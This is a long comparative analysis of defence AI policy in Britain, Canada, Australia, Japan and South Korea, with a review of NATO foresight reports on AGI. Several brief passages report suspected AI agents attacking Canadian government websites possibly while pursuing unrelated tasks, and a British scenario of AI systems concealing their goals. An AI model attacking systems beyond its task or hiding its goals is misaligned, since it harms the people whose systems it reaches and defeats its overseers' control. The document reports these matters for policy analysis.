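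They urged faster adoption, writing that Britain must exploit AI faster than its adversaries or lose its operational advantage, and that "the stakes could not be higher". They wanted staff to give up scepticism and occasional use. A new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce answers directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, according to the Ministry of Defence's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. It will work on combining intelligence, understanding the electromagnetic environment, automating plans and directing swarms of drones.

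Four of the promised actions concern frontier AI or wider strategy. The ministry will aim to offer frontier models "as soon as possible across all classifications", including on secret networks. It will produce a rolling brief on what frontier AI can do and what adversaries intend to do with it. It will assess how AI changes deterrence. It will also explore ways, with the AI Security Institute (AISI), to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task".

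That last action is the most interesting for safety because JSP 936, like NATO's reliability principle, works best on systems with a fixed job, and the ministry now wants a method for models without one. But it has promised only to explore the idea, while the models are to arrive as soon as possible, and the letter does not require the method to be ready first.

The letter does not mention AGI, existential risk or loss of control, and its list of actions does not include the advisory panel that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted. The letter was meant to get staff using AI and was an unlikely place for warnings, so the omission proves little about what its signatories believe. Still, the ministry had raised existential risk when the best public models could barely hold a conversation, and it considered the models discussed in the letter smarter than people with doctorates.

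### Dependence on American technology

Two further actions in the letter suggest that Britain's second worry is dependence on the United States. The ministry promised to work with the US government to help Britain get access to American frontier models, which increases that dependence. It also promised to design its purchasing so that no single supplier could lock it in, which is meant to limit the damage.

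In 2022 the Ministry of Defence planned to work out which AI components Britain needed to have onshore and which it could share with allies. By autumn 2026 concern about dependence had grown. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) described anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off technology British forces rely on. Some policymakers thought Britain was tying itself more closely to an ally it could not trust.

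The government of Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, has responded by seeking several partners. In August it made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, whose database holds more than 6 million detections of tanks, drones and other objects. Up to 12 British companies will be able to use the data to develop AI for drone swarms, according to the Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. In September Burnham announced work on an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States.

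In December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners, both British, under a £180 million procurement programme. Arondite will help the ministry run AI across its systems, and Doubleword will try to make the state's computing power cheaper. Neither contract is for training a frontier model, so Britain will own more of the software around the most capable models but will probably still get the models themselves from the United States. The programme is also small compared with the Defence Investment Plan's allocation for autonomous systems, which War on the Rocks puts at $6.6 billion or more by 2030.

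The British defence ministry's main concern is still falling behind adversaries. Healey's successor, Wes Streeting, told the Farnborough Airshow, "We must match the speed at which our adversaries are developing AI technology", according to AJ Bell's *Defence Secretary Streeting calls for UK defence to boost use of AI*. Other parts of government handle most hazards from the technology itself. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported. Britain's intelligence chiefs have also spoken more openly than the defence ministry about AI that escapes human control.

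### RAND Europe's study and events since

In March 2024 the British defence ministry's AI policy unit and the Foreign Office commissioned RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024), a study of the larger dangers of military AI. They did so because existing research had mostly dealt with the battlefield or with civilian topics such as AI safety, and had neglected how military AI affects relations between states.

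In one month, the researchers reviewed about 200 sources from a longlist of 1,500 and interviewed more than 50 people from governments, the UN, NATO, industry, AI companies, universities and campaign groups. They also drew on seven workshops or webinars and two parliamentary inquiries. They refined their framework with the two departments that had commissioned it, which made it more useful to officials but somewhat less independent. The study summarises expert opinion, and a month of interviews could not measure how likely any of the dangers were.

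RAND Europe found that debate often favours a few high-profile subjects, such as lethal autonomous weapons and AGI, at the expense of others. It also tended to focus on tactics over strategy, risks over opportunities, and immediate effects over longer-term consequences. The researchers still count the potentially catastrophic risks of any future AGI among the most critical dangers. The others are deepfakes that distort military decisions in a crisis, non-state groups that gain new weapons (in the worst case biological ones), and AI's effects on escalation and nuclear stability.

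The complaint about AGI does not describe British defence policy well. The ministry included general AI in a diagram in 2022, its reviewers mentioned AGI in one sentence in 2025, and its leaders did not mention it in their 2026 letter. If discussion of AGI was crowding out other subjects, this was happening at conferences. The complaint about risks and opportunities also looks dated, because the letter is almost entirely about opportunities.

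Events on the battlefield have both weakened and supported the RAND researchers' view that autonomous weapons were getting too much attention while other subjects were neglected. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in what War on the Rocks described as reportedly the first documented case of civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. That makes the researchers' view harder to defend. But in the war in Iran, an algorithm reportedly picked out a school as a target from old data, and the people checking it failed to catch the error before an American strike. That system was advising humans, so a debate about fully autonomous weapons would have missed it. The case illustrates the kind of neglected subject the researchers had in mind, although the accounts of the strike remain allegations.

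The October preparations for incidents with autonomous AI lend support to those who worried about very capable systems. But the preparations concern systems that exist or soon will, and a government can plan for a model that does damage on its own without believing in AGI.

RAND Europe's list of the most critical dangers omits reliance on another country's models, which was a concern in Westminster two years later. The researchers recognised that private companies drive AI, but they emphasised how widely available the technology was and how fast it was spreading. That is true of much of AI but less true of the best American models, which the ministry now needs Washington's help to obtain. The study's case for more strategic work has held up better, since the assessment of AI and deterrence had still only been promised by June 2026.

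### France and Germany

France puts more emphasis on avoiding dependence. Its armed forces ministry set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024 so that the country could master the technology itself and not rely on other powers. The National Strategic Review of July 2025, which sets out France's overall defence and security policy, also ties scientific and technological excellence to French and European sovereignty. But the ministry still needed a foreign company to build the agency's classified supercomputer. It chose a partnership between Orange, which is French, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which is American. French forces control the machine and the secrets on it.

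Germany's National Security Strategy of 2023 also makes technological and digital sovereignty a matter of security, though it covers the whole government and says less about what the defence ministry wants from AI. More recent evidence comes from Germany's cooperation with Britain. The two countries agreed closer defence ties in the Trinity House agreement of 2024 and added cyber defence a year later. *London und Berlin wollen Militär-Zusammenarbeit auf KI ausweiten*, a news report from the Swiss site cash.ch, described plans to add AI. Streeting made the case for this in an article, arguing that adversaries had always been willing to do harm and now had new capabilities, and blaming Russia for much of the sabotage in Europe. Germany's readiness to work with Britain suggests that it wants European partners in military AI. But Streeting was giving British reasons, which don't show whether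 the German government fears Russian AI more than dependence on American suppliers.

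## Defence AI policy in Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea

Canada is a NATO member, while Australia, Japan and South Korea are partners that had no vote on the alliance's AI strategy. All four rely on defence treaties with the United States. Their defence ministries want AI for many of the same jobs as Britain's does, but for somewhat different reasons. Canada's military leaders worried about falling out of step with their allies, while Japan and South Korea are running short of young people to recruit. The plainest warnings about frontier AI come from cyber agencies rather than military commands.

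### Canada's defence strategy

In *The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), Canada's Department of National Defence set a goal of becoming "AI-enabled" by 2030. In the foreword, General Wayne Eyre, then chief of the defence staff, and Bill Matthews, then the department's senior civil servant, argued that allies were adopting AI quickly and that Canadian forces had to sense, decide and act at the same pace or "lose our credibility and relevance as a fighting force". They discussed competitors and potential adversaries second, writing that AI was getting cheaper for them every day.

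The department defined AI as a computer's ability to do things normally associated with human cognition, such as reasoning, learning and self-improvement. It classed even the most advanced AI of the day as "narrow AI", meaning tools for specific tasks such as recognising patterns or spotting anomalies. General AI would perform any cognitive task at least as well as a person. Experts disagreed about when or whether anyone would develop it, so the department placed such systems "outside the scope of this Strategy".

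This is a weak reason for ignoring a danger. Armed forces spend much of their time preparing for events that experts disagree about, and the British ministry had promised two years earlier to keep even existential risks in view. But it is reasonable to leave AGI out of a plan for buying and using equipment, because nobody can write a training course for a machine that doesn't exist, and most of the strategy is about data, staff, training and procurement. The exclusion therefore shows where the department stopped planning, and is little evidence of how likely its officials thought AGI was.

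The word "narrow" is harder to defend, because it implies a tool with one task. In the same chapter, the department described large language models that produce text, images and computer code and can assist scientific research. NATO's revised strategy of the same year put frontier models in their own category. The Canadian scheme classed systems only as narrow or fully general, and the models that now worry Canada's cyber agency fall somewhere in between.

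A chart comparing human and artificial intelligence is also dated. In it, the department said that AI "cannot learn across problems" and cannot take into account facts from outside its training data. Chatbots with search engines could already use such facts when the strategy came out. The department also listed an inability to "understand the implications of decisions", but whether AI can do this depends partly on what "understand" means.

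The two worked examples show what the department had in mind, and neither could do much harm by going wrong. In the first, its researchers trained a neural network on three years of sensor data from four systems on navy ships to detect the anomalies that come before a breakdown. In early results, it predicted the need for repairs up to a week ahead 75% of the time, with some false alarms. The second was a chatbot that answered questions about military dress rules, with over 90% accuracy according to its developers.

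The department named only China as a competitor in AI, citing its plan to achieve global dominance in the field by 2030. It also discussed the dangers of leaked secrets, cyberattacks, manipulation and bias. It worried that its partners could become a strategic weakness, because much of the best AI work happens in companies and universities, which foreign states target for espionage.

Canada's rule on lethal force is firmer than NATO's. Canadian policy is that people should be involved in AI systems to a degree that matches the risk, and that applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". Under NATO's principles, judgment need only be "appropriate". The Canadian rule does not specify how long that person has to decide or what they can see. People checked the targets before the reported American strike on an Iranian school and missed the error.

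The department came closest to addressing loss of control when it said it wanted to develop confidence-building measures with other countries, including open channels for discussing accidents, unexpected behaviour by AI systems and "emergent effects" when several systems interact. Like the British proposal for codes of conduct, this treats misbehaving AI as something that could cause conflict between states.

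### What followed the strategy

Canada's Department of National Defence acknowledged that it had started with no AI roadmap and with each command running its own projects. It also acknowledged that specialists had complained that expertise in AI limited their careers, and that some had left as a result. The main remedy was a central AI office, which opened in summer 2024. The department's *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026) describes the office's playbooks, case studies, risk guidance, inventory of projects and annual conference.

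The strategy had also promised an assessment of how mature the forces' use of AI was, with indicators to measure progress. The 2026 article gives no figures on maturity or progress, but it was written for staff, so they may exist elsewhere. It calls Canada's expertise in "frontier technologies" a national strength but doesn't discuss the risks of frontier models.

### Canada's cyber and security agencies

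The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is the public arm of the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's counterpart to GCHQ. Its advisory *Frontier artificial intelligence* defines frontier AI much as the British government does. The advisory singles out Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, for "unprecedented capabilities" in finding software vulnerabilities on its own, writing code to exploit previously unknown flaws, and coordinating multi-stage attacks. The centre expects models to keep improving faster than the industry predicts.

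The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) issued a national statement on 24 June 2026, after a joint warning by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies. The centre said that frontier models help attackers find and exploit weaknesses much faster, in some cases cutting the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours. AI also lets less skilled people carry out more sophisticated attacks. It wanted senior executives to deal with these threats themselves rather than leave them to technicians.

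Its advice was mostly what cyber agencies have recommended for years: install security patches promptly, use strong authentication, keep important systems separate and replace old ones. This follows from the centre's account of the threat, though it may look weak beside the warning. If AI mainly helps attackers exploit familiar kinds of weakness faster, fixing those weaknesses sooner is the right response. It would be less adequate against a model that keeps finding new ones.

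The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's main threat assessment, the *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026*, is better evidence than the statement because it draws on classified material as well as public reporting. In it, the centre judged that AI was lowering the barriers to malicious cyber activity. NDTV Profit's *Canada Detects AI-Assisted Cyberattack, May Shut Down Public-Facing Websites Temporarily* reports that in earlier assessments CSE thought it very likely that Russia and China would remain responsible for most of the AI-enabled cyber activity and disinformation traceable to a state.

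On 30 November 2026 the Canadian government disclosed several weeks of unauthorised activity in its networks, apparently by attackers using AI tools. The defence minister, David McGuinty, said his department was among those hit and had taken down a recruitment website, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026). Intruders also got into the foreign ministry's portal for export permits, which covers military goods. That breach affected about 4,600 people and organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*.

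Prime Minister Mark Carney said developments in AI would only increase the threat. The head of CSE, Scott Jones, was calmer. He told a conference that AI was making both attacks and defence easier, and that people should expect disruption to digital services without despairing: "we are not doomed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *‘We are not doomed’*). The government had not publicly blamed any country. It had also not explained how it knew the intruders used AI, so the case supports the agency's warnings but does not prove how much difference AI made.

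Two other reports from the same autumn may describe AI agents acting in ways their operators never wanted, rather than people using AI as a weapon. In October the research firm Transluce warned Canada of an apparent attempt by an AI system to break into Library and Archives Canada, according to BetaKit. Shortly before the November disclosure, CSE said it knew of reports of suspected AI agents targeting public websites, including the government's. It is unclear from either report whether a criminal directed the agent or it attacked while pursuing some other task, but a defender has to block the attack in both cases.

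Canada's security agencies are also adopting AI. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates espionage and terrorism, planned to test AI tools for transcription and translation, as well as a chatbot that helps write documents, according to Castanet's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security*. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) uses machine learning to detect and classify malicious software. The watchdog that oversees both agencies has opened a review of how they use and govern AI.

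### General AI elsewhere in the Canadian government

Two years after Canada's defence department put general AI out of scope, other parts of the government were taking it more seriously. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a scenario exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. According to the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, the exercise concluded that governments should immediately start preparing for AI that matches or surpasses people within five years. More than thirty MPs and senators from several parties want Canada to treat superintelligence as a national security priority.

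A scenario exercise is strategic foresight, and its conclusion doesn't bind the cabinet. Organisers also choose the scenario, so officials who spend a day imagining superhuman AI are likely to leave thinking that someone should prepare for it. Still, the office that ran this exercise is much closer to the prime minister than a team of NATO analysts is to any government. The network also answered the objection that Canada doesn't need to plan for AGI because it won't build one. It thought this reasoning was backwards, and that several of the serious risks, such as AI-enabled biological weapons, could arrive before AI surpasses people, though it made an exception for loss of control.

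On 29 October 2026 the Canadian government published its first national security strategy in more than two decades. BetaKit's *Canada's new national security strategy puts tech front and centre* reports that the strategy lists frontier AI among the challenges Canada must withstand, alongside great-power rivalry, authoritarian aggression, climate change and pandemics. This ranks frontier AI high, given that the defence strategy had no separate category for it. But the new strategy is 13 pages long and sets out broad intentions, and the list doesn't show which danger from frontier AI the government had in mind.

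The spending announced on the same day suggests that the government is concerned about dependence on foreign suppliers. Carney said his government would invest C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian developer of frontier models. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, defended the investment by saying that "sovereignty is a form of safety". A domestic supplier offers protection against a foreign government cutting off access or reading Canadian data, but a Canadian model could misbehave just as badly as an American one.

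### Australia

Australia renewed its main document, the National Defence Strategy, in April 2026. The Australian Department of Defence's factsheet *2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026) describes a "more dangerous and unpredictable era" in which states are readier to use force. It lists advances in AI and autonomous systems among the causes, as part of the changing character of war. It also calls for greater self-reliance over the longer term. Defence spending is to reach 3% of GDP by 2033 under NATO's definition, according to the department's *2026 National Defence Strategy and Integrated Investment Program* (2026).

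Australia's 2026 National Defence Strategy gives AI more prominence than the 2024 edition did. The Strategist's *NDS 2026* (2026), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that the government now explicitly calls AI a core enabler. It also finds that the government now describes cyber threats as present rather than as something to prepare for. The strategy's companion document, the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), makes AI one of six research priorities, alongside hypersonic weapons, lasers, autonomous systems, quantum technology and undersea warfare.

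The AI heading is new, and the trade publication EX2 counts AI as an all-new priority, but the 2024 list already had "Trusted Autonomy", which is hard to achieve without AI. The new list has "autonomous systems" instead. Dropping "trusted" from a heading is weak evidence of a change in policy, though it matches NATO's leaders no longer mentioning responsible use at Ankara.

All these texts present AI mainly as a source of military advantage. The 2026 strategy, as Cyber Daily quotes it, lists AI and autonomy among the "force multipliers" that Australia is helping to develop with others. The full list closely resembles the technologies that Australia, Britain and the United States work on together under AUKUS, their 2021 security pact. Australia therefore pursues self-reliance partly through joint projects with the United States, the country it relies on most.

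Australia has preferred a series of checks to a single rule for human control of weapons. In a 2019 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it described control as a system that begins with design and legal review and continues through training, rules of engagement and command. In 2021, defence scientists added a method for ethical AI based on responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, but this was a technical report, not an order to the forces. Australia's system covers more of a weapon's life than Canada's human-in-the-loop approach, but outsiders would find it harder to tell when Australia had broken it because no single check has to be met.

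The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security service, has discussed AI mostly as a tool for propagandists and extremists. In his annual threat assessment of February 2025, its head, Mike Burgess, expected AI to enable disinformation and deepfakes that erode trust in institutions. At the Lowy Institute in Sydney that November, he warned that it could make online radicalisation much worse. The speeches are good evidence of how ASIO expects the people it investigates to use AI. Australia's cyber agency issued the country's official warning about frontier models specifically when it joined the Five Eyes statement of June 2026.

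### Japan

Japan's Ministry of Defense adopted its first basic policy on AI on 2 July 2024. The minister, Minoru Kihara, announced it together with a plan for recruiting cyber specialists, and referred to new ways of warfare such as asymmetric attacks through cyberspace (Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024*, 2024). He also linked the policy to Japan's "rapidly declining and aging" population, which he said required the forces to use people more efficiently than ever (The Japan Times, 2024). The newspaper reported that Japan also wanted to keep up with China and the United States in military AI.

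Japan's defence AI policy sets out seven fields for AI. One is detecting and identifying targets with radar and satellite images, according to Asian Military Review's *The Ministry of Defense sets its first AI policy*. The others include command, logistics, cyber security and office work. Like Canada, Japan treats AI as a set of uses. *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025), from the Singapore research school RSIS, calls Japan's progress "cautious but steady". It places the policy in the context of Chinese activity all around Japan, North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, and Russia's closer cooperation with both countries.

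A year later the ministry turned part of the policy into guidelines on the responsible use of AI in the research and development of defence equipment, which Kihara's successor, Gen Nakatani, announced on 6 June 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025)). The ministry sorts equipment into high and low risk, mainly by whether the AI affects the use of destructive force. High-risk projects need a technical review and a legal and policy review, the second of which covers human involvement. Japan has said since 2019 that it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that work with no human involvement, and the guidelines give officials a point at which to stop such a project.

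*Responsible AI Application Guideline* (2025), the Japanese Ministry of Defense's English summary, illustrates tasks that include carrying supplies, carrying patients and destroying an enemy's unmanned ground vehicles. Similar navigation software could steer a vehicle in all three, but a mistake in the last could kill somebody. Sorting by use handles this difference well, though it has the same trouble with general-purpose models as NATO's reliability principle. The guidelines also focus on research and development, so reviewers may never see a commercial model that the ministry only rents.

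Both documents fall under Japan's 2022 national security strategy. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025, promised to revise that strategy and its two accompanying defence plans by the end of 2026, so the AI policy may soon have to serve different aims. The current case for AI is based on manpower and new forms of attack, and the ministry doesn't appear to have published a policy on AGI.

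### South Korea

Of the four countries, South Korea has tied AI most closely to the size of its army. The Ministry of National Defense's reform plan, *「Defense Innovation 4.0」Fostering Robust Armed Forces of AI Science and Technology*, has two main military aims. The first is to strengthen deterrence against North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles. The second is to resolve a manpower shortage by moving to a smaller force built around "manned-unmanned" systems, in which soldiers work with drones and robots. For example, a pilot might fly with several uncrewed aircraft, or an infantry unit might send a robot ahead to look for mines.

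The plan dates from the previous government, but the idea has survived a change of president. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense listed an "AI-based robust military" among its main aims for 2026 in *Fully Committed to Building an Advanced, Strong Military Trusted by the People*. In June the defence minister, Ahn Gyu-baek, announced a broad shift to unmanned combat. Jeon (2026) reported that the forces will buy large numbers of expendable drones and field a home-grown long-range loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target. They will also expand their defences against drones, including with new lasers.

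South Korea's defence ministry shows its commitment to AI most clearly in its budget. For 2026 it proposed 340.2 billion won (about $244 million) for AI-based manned-unmanned teaming, up 78%, according to MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects* (2025). For 2027 it plans to spend 772.7 billion won (about $568 million) on AI-based systems and manned-unmanned teams together, 55.5% more than in 2026, according to MLex's *South Korean defense ministry to spend 55% more on AI, new tech* (2026). The two amounts are not directly comparable because the second covers a wider category. The 55.5% increase implies a 2026 budget of about 497 billion won for that category. Teaming made up roughly two-thirds of this if both reports categorise the spending in the same way.

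Officials have also tried to help local companies. A defence AI meeting in August 2025 covered private firms' access to military data, and the ministry said it now had the organisation and money to start practical work, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Policy and Battle Assistants" to Be Introduced*. This data is valuable because companies can't easily collect material such as pictures of North Korean tanks themselves.

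South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. It places safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but exempts AI used solely for national defence or security. The exemption presumably doesn't cover a commercial model that the military rents, since civilians use it too. If a company builds a model only for the military, the defence ministry has to supply its own safeguards.

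The ministry's safeguards are less visible than its spending. South Korea hosted the 2024 international summit on responsible military AI, so its government knows the arguments about human control, but it doesn't appear to have published a defence rule as clear as Canada's or a position on AGI. A manned-unmanned force keeps people in the formation, but as recruits become scarcer, each person may have to supervise more machines, which is how passive loss of control begins.

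### Why the four differ

Shrinking recruitment explains a good part of the difference. Japan and South Korea are using AI to fill posts they don't expect to recruit people for, so a delay leaves those posts empty. In Canada, by contrast, applications to join the forces had risen by nearly 13% when Carney launched his defence industrial strategy in February 2026, according to Wawa-news' *PM Carney launches Canada’s first Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026). Canada's defence department wanted AI to free personnel from dull or dangerous tasks, and it could set a strict rule on lethal force because it was not planning for a shortage of soldiers.

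The nearest adversary also affects each country's priorities. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed enemy across a land border and buys drones in bulk. Japan must monitor a large area of sea and sky, which fits its interest in radar and satellite images. Australia is far from any likely opponent and has listed long-range weapons and undersea warfare alongside AI. Canada's adversaries can reach it most easily through its computer networks, which may be why its cyber agency has said more about frontier AI than its defence department has.

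Five Eyes membership probably matters more than geography, which can't be the whole explanation because North Korean and Chinese hackers reach Seoul and Tokyo just as easily. The Canadian and Australian cyber agencies issue warnings jointly with their American and British counterparts. Japan and South Korea are outside that arrangement, so their absence from a Five Eyes text shows nothing about what their own agencies think.

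Canada has complained most openly about dependence on the United States. When Prime Minister Mark Carney presented a national AI strategy in June 2026, he warned that others could turn foreign AI platforms against Canadians. AP's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026) quotes the strategy's description of AI as a game "dominated by hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies). Carney proposed a public supercomputer and a coalition of democracies that would pool research, computing power and purchasing. Yet the defence department's first reason for adopting AI was to keep pace with allies, above all the Americans, with whom Canada runs continental air defence. A Canadian model would reduce the country's dependence but would also have to work with American systems.

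Domestic industry limits what each government can do about this. Canada can buy a stake in Cohere, a Canadian AI company. South Korea builds many of its own weapons and can give local firms military data. Australia has chosen to develop AI jointly with two allies. These choices affect who supplies the AI, but a ministry can make any of them without taking a position on AGI.

| Question | Canada | Australia | Japan | South Korea |
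|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main defence document | AI strategy, 2024 | National Defence Strategy, 2026 | Basic policy on AI, 2024 | Defense Innovation 4.0, with the yearly budget |
| What AI means in it | Computers doing what people do by thinking, but only narrow AI | A core enabler and research priority | A tool for seven fields | The basis of a smaller force of people and machines |
| Threats named | China; leaks, cyberattack, spying on partners | States readier to use force; disinformation and radicalisation (ASIO) | New ways of warfare, including cyberattack | North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles |
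| Human control | A human in the loop for lethal force | Checks throughout a weapon's life | Review of high-risk equipment; no fully autonomous lethal weapons | No comparably plain rule apparent |
| Frontier AI | Cyber agency's warnings; listed in the national security strategy | Cyber agency joined the Five Eyes warning | No separate defence policy apparent | Civilian law covers the largest models and exempts defence |
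| AGI | Outside the defence strategy; subject of a Privy Council Office exercise | No defence policy apparent | No defence policy apparent | No defence policy apparent |
| Main pressure to adopt | Keeping pace with allies | Self-reliance and distance | Falling population | Falling population and North Korea |

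## General AI in NATO and national foresight reports

Foresight reports, which look ahead to 2045 or 2055, are the official defence documents where artificial general intelligence (AGI) most belongs. Canada's defence department left it out of a plan for buying and using equipment, where the omission is easier to excuse. NATO's scientists have mentioned AGI a few times, without saying when it might arrive. The British government went much further in July 2026, when it published a scenario in which AI systems outperform experts at nearly everything from 2029 and conceal their goals.

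### How analysts make these reports

Most foresight reports combine the same few methods. Analysts search publications for early signs of change (horizon scanning) and ask experts how mature a technology is and how much it will matter. They also write scenarios, short accounts of different futures, so that planners can consider how a plan would fare in each.

For *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023), NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) reviewed over four thousand articles, books and other documents, and surveyed its network of about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. It used almost a hundred "watch cards", on which its specialist panels record technologies that might be disruptive. It also drew on a tabletop exercise with over 200 players from the armed forces, industry and universities, and on a computer model that looks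 for patterns in millions of English-language papers. Reding, a senior scientific adviser at the STO, called the model's analysis "more indicative than definitive".

The 2023 report and its 2025 successor both have a disclaimer that they are advice and not the official position of NATO or any government. The British defence ministry's *Global Strategic Trends* likewise does not represent official policy, and in a separate study of long-term risks the British government cautioned that even the countermeasures it described might not be current policy.

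Allied Command Transformation (ACT) runs its own foresight series, whose two main products are the Strategic Foresight Analysis and the Future Operating Environment, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026). NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024) is meant to give allies a shared picture of their security environment until 2043, because their ideas about the future "do not align by default". ACT assumed that the present attitudes of NATO's competitors would last. This is a big assumption over twenty years, although the analysis would be unmanageable without some fixed points.

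### General AI in the STO's reports

Reding and colleagues mentioned General AI four times in their AI appendix. They included it in a list of keywords and expected the next generation of AI methods to lead towards it. They also thought that computer chips modelled on the brain would help both NATO and its opponents along a "path toward General AI", with "attendant concerns about the long-term implications". They did not explain these concerns.

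The fourth mention is on a "conjecture card", a short prompt for discussion or a wargame. The card describes a general AI that has surpassed humanity's capabilities, which goes well beyond the usual meaning of AGI as a machine that matches people. Other cards describe soldiers with direct neural links to AI, and AI systems that co-author research and may hold patents. The STO noted that the cards do not necessarily reflect anything NATO or its members are researching, and it gave no dates or probabilities for the scenarios.

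Reding and colleagues said more about AI that behaves in unexpected ways, mostly in a passage on NATO's opponents. They called such behaviour both a strength and a serious potential liability. An opponent with looser legal and ethical limits might field weapons whose actions were "often unpredictable and inexplicable". These weapons would make a formidable adversary, though they would presumably also endanger their owners.

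The NATO Science & Technology Organization's 2025 report mentions AGI only once, in the conditional sentence about its "even more revolutionary" effects. That sentence is in a passage about how AI will change research, and the next few sentences cover data, energy and supplies of gallium and germanium. The STO did not define AGI there or estimate how likely it was or when it might arrive. Independent researchers have been more specific. In a paper on Europe's preparedness, RAND Europe (2025) defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work.

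The 2025 report is also harder to check than the 2023 one, in which Reding and colleagues gave dates for individual areas of technology. In 2025, the STO published a chart that rates six broad trends by their impact on NATO and the time they will take to mature, and one of these trends combines AI with quantum technology. Millions of people already used AI, whereas the STO expected quantum computing to need several more years, so readers can learn little about either from a single rating. A second, classified volume contains recommendations for NATO's leaders, so the alliance may have more precise estimates that it does not publish.

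The STO was much more direct about biological weapons. It warned that AI tools trained on biological data, used together with gene editing, could help someone create new pathogens that resist existing countermeasures. It thought synthetic bioweapons could become as harmful as nuclear weapons in the long term, and that making them would probably not require the money of a powerful state or a large organisation. This warning of a catastrophic risk is more serious than anything in NATO's agreed AI strategy. But it appears only in the chapter on biotechnology, where AI is one of several contributing technologies, and not in the chapter on AI.

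Outside critics have focused on more everyday matters. *A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* argues that the STO should have addressed public trust in autonomous systems and civilian law, such as the European Union's data protection rules, more explicitly. The STO did devote a chapter to public trust, but it is mostly about disinformation.

### Checking a forecast from 2023

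In their AI appendix, Reding and colleagues include a table of survey results that gives the date for "Advanced AI" as "2035 or (+)". The prediction is worth remembering because, as the writer Malcolm Gladwell remarks at the start of their concluding chapter, people soon forget the predictions that turn out wrong.

The same row lists a technology readiness level of 3 to 4 on a nine-level scale that comes from NASA. At levels 3 and 4, a technology has worked as a proof of concept or as a component in a laboratory. At level 9, which the STO treats as full maturity, a complete system has succeeded in real missions. The plainest reading is that the STO's experts expected advanced AI to need at least another twelve years to get from the laboratory to proven use. They also rated its likely impact as "revolutionary", which the STO defined as more than doubling performance or making possible what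 people had thought impractical.

By late 2026 the most capable models were already in use outside the laboratory. Canada's cyber security centre said one model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and NATO's leaders had announced they were adopting powerful AI models. If "advanced AI" meant systems like these, the forecast was about nine years too late.

It may have meant something else, since the appendix's section on advanced AI covers methods from linear regression, about two centuries old, to a coming "third wave" of systems that adapt to their context and can explain themselves. Explaining AI output is still a problem, as NATO's trouble with sharing AI-processed intelligence shows. Leaders who announce that they are adopting a model have not shown that it works in a war. The experts underestimated what models would be able to do, but they could still be right about when armed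 forces can depend on them.

The miss was partly bad luck. The watch cards were current as of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, and the report came out in March 2023. But the STO already had some of the evidence. It illustrated the report with Stable Diffusion, a generative AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions, while the text described generative AI as one of the field's most challenging areas.

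The readiness scale probably made the forecast worse. It suits missiles and radars, which engineers design for a specific purpose and test in stages before use. A company can quickly release a general-purpose model to the public, and armed forces then look for uses for it. A panel that watches for prototypes in a "relevant environment" may therefore see little until the technology is already in wide use. The category was also too broad for anyone to score the forecast fairly, because it covered both old statistical methods and machines that don't exist yet.

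One wrong forecast doesn't discredit the method. The next row of the same table gives 2025 to 2030 for applications of AI, which looks about right. The appendix also contains a warning that an "AI winter", a collapse of interest in the field, could come within five to ten years. It is too early to judge that forecast, because the period began in 2025 if counted from the STO's 2020 edition, which the appendix cites, or will begin in 2028 if counted from the appendix itself.

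### The Atlantic Council's study of attacks on military AI

A 2026 Atlantic Council study, produced with the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist, examines how an enemy might attack allied AI and whether such attacks could lead to nuclear escalation. The researchers used horizon scanning, expert interviews, scenario modelling and a workshop in Washington held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

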